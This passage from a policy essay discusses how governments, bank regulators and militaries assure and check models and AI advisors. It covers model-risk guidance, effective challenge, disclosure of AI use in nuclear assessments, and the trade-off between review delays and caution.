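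The 2025 edition covers AI, which it treats as a kind of "black box" because people cannot easily see how it works. It puts more weight on expert testing of outputs, and on regular retesting in case accuracy declines. The Government Analysis Function also warns that people are more likely to misuse a model that serves many purposes. A general-purpose chatbot is the extreme case. An assurer could approve a rail model for one competition, but with a chatbot the assurer also has to check each important answer against the original documents, because asking the same chatbot whether it was right would not be an independent check.

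### What modellers should admit

Officials need to know a model's limits to respect them. In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020), a manifesto published in *Nature* early in the pandemic, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues asked modellers to pay attention to assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns. By hubris they meant adding complexity that the data cannot support. Framing concerns how people's interests influence their choice of question and method. They also wanted experts to say when a question has no numerical answer.

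The manifesto is a statement of principles, so its value depends on whether people turn them into tests. The later study of CovidSim's inputs is a good example of a test of assumptions. Testers can do something similar with a language model by changing the wording of a question or the name of a country.

The last principle may be the hardest to apply to AI advisors. Vallance could have told a minister that nobody knew the answer. A chatbot may also say this, but a minister who wants a number can tell it to give one.

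### Giving the critic some power

Banks use models to lend and invest, and American regulators have long expected somebody to challenge those models. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve called this *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get changes made. It said such challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence.

Several critics in earlier cases were competent but had little influence. KGB officers in London thought Moscow was wrong about the threat of an American attack, and two told their chief so, but they had good reason to keep sending the reports that headquarters praised. Sam Adams knew the evidence on enemy strength in Vietnam as well as anyone, but the CIA still gave way to the military command. A rule requiring someone to review the figures would not have helped these critics much. They needed the power to stop a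 report or attach an objection that the leader would see.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of effective challenge, which means that a model's critics should have the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. It also advises banks to consider whether several of their models share data or assumptions and so might fail together, as the British epidemic models could have done in March 2020.

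The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced a plan to ask for information about how banks use these two kinds of AI.

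The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a September executive order, and acknowledges that AI helped write the document. The framework sets no expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The best idea in OCC (2026) is that a bank can match its controls to the consequences of a failure, how much authority the technology has been given and how closely people oversee it, regardless of how sophisticated it is. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents.

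A government could use the same rule, but it would have to reclassify an answer when somebody finds a new use for it. The false report about the Chinese ship began with an analyst's query to a chatbot, and the consequences became serious only when officers started planning to board the ship. The checks should have become stricter then.

Banks can also compare predicted losses with actual losses on thousands of loans, so they should eventually detect a bad model. A cabinet lacks this advantage because a prime minister may face only two or three military crises in a career.

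### Military and nuclear decisions

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, an April 2025 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers AI systems that help commanders understand a situation and decide faster. It recommends that militaries define clearly what each system is for, train the people who use it, and guard against biased data and automation bias. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support the first two recommendations, because the Army had set the system up for heavy missile attacks and trained its crews to trust the software. A language model's purpose will be harder to define, because people value it for answering almost any question.

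For nuclear weapons, governments have mostly discussed who makes the final decision to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that humans should keep control of that decision. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, welcomes the agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) but thinks it draws attention away from a less obvious problem. He found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But AI used in ordinary intelligence and planning could influence what a president believes when deciding whether to launch.

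France, Britain and the United States had made a more broadly worded pledge in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations. They promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. Read literally, "informing" would extend the pledge to intelligence assessments as well as launch orders, though the paper did not mention AI. The US State Department included similar wording in a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

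Shanahan proposes that officials should at least have to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He considered the language models of 2025 "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for such work. That judgement will soon be out of date, but disclosure will still matter, because a president needs to know where a claim came from even if the model is good.

A useful disclosure of AI use would identify which claims rest on the model's judgement and what a person did to check them. It would also have to stay attached to a claim when somebody copies it into another report. A label such as "prepared with AI" would not be enough, because once analysts use AI for nearly everything, the label will appear on nearly every page and readers will stop noticing it.

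The head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it under human authority. These aims can conflict, because if a faster system leads commanders to decide sooner, people have less time to exercise that authority.

### Time, rubber stamps and excessive caution

Checking a model can delay action in a crisis. If infections double every four days, they grow by 41 per cent during a two-day review. The Government Analysis Function accepts that the need for an answer may sometimes outweigh the risk of poor quality. The Federal Reserve lets banks use a model before they have finished validating it, but advises them to tell the people affected about its limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

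Governments can do much of the work of checking a model before a crisis. In 1980, officers could compare two kinds of sensor within minutes because engineers had already built both, and a government can likewise test an AI advisor in advance. Leaders can also take a reversible step while checks continue, as Strategic Air Command did when it had bomber crews start their engines. Shanahan points out that nuclear decisions may allow only minutes in some scenarios but days or weeks in others, so a shortage of time does not justify skipping every check.

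Another objection is that the human reviewer may approve whatever the machine produces. Even the West Point cadets, who did better than civilians, sometimes followed wrong advice that they could have checked against a picture. A reviewer with 60 reports to read in a morning may do worse, and the reviewer's signature will still make the next reader more confident in the report.

Managers can measure this problem by planting errors. Britain's energy department already trains people to check models by giving them a sabotaged one. An intelligence agency could insert false claims into some of the AI-written reports its reviewers receive, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove them all before the reports go any further.

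Strict reviewers also reject good advice. Suppose an AI advisor gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors but also rejects 5 per cent of the correct answers will stop 30 bad answers and lose about 48 good ones. The review is probably not worth the trouble if the answers are suggestions for a speech, but it almost certainly is if they are reasons to board a foreign ship.

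The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the old bank guidance was designed to fight the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models. Governments also need to recognise both risks. Japan's nuclear regulator, for example, was too cautious after Fukushima when it removed dispersion forecasts from evacuation decisions, even for planned releases.
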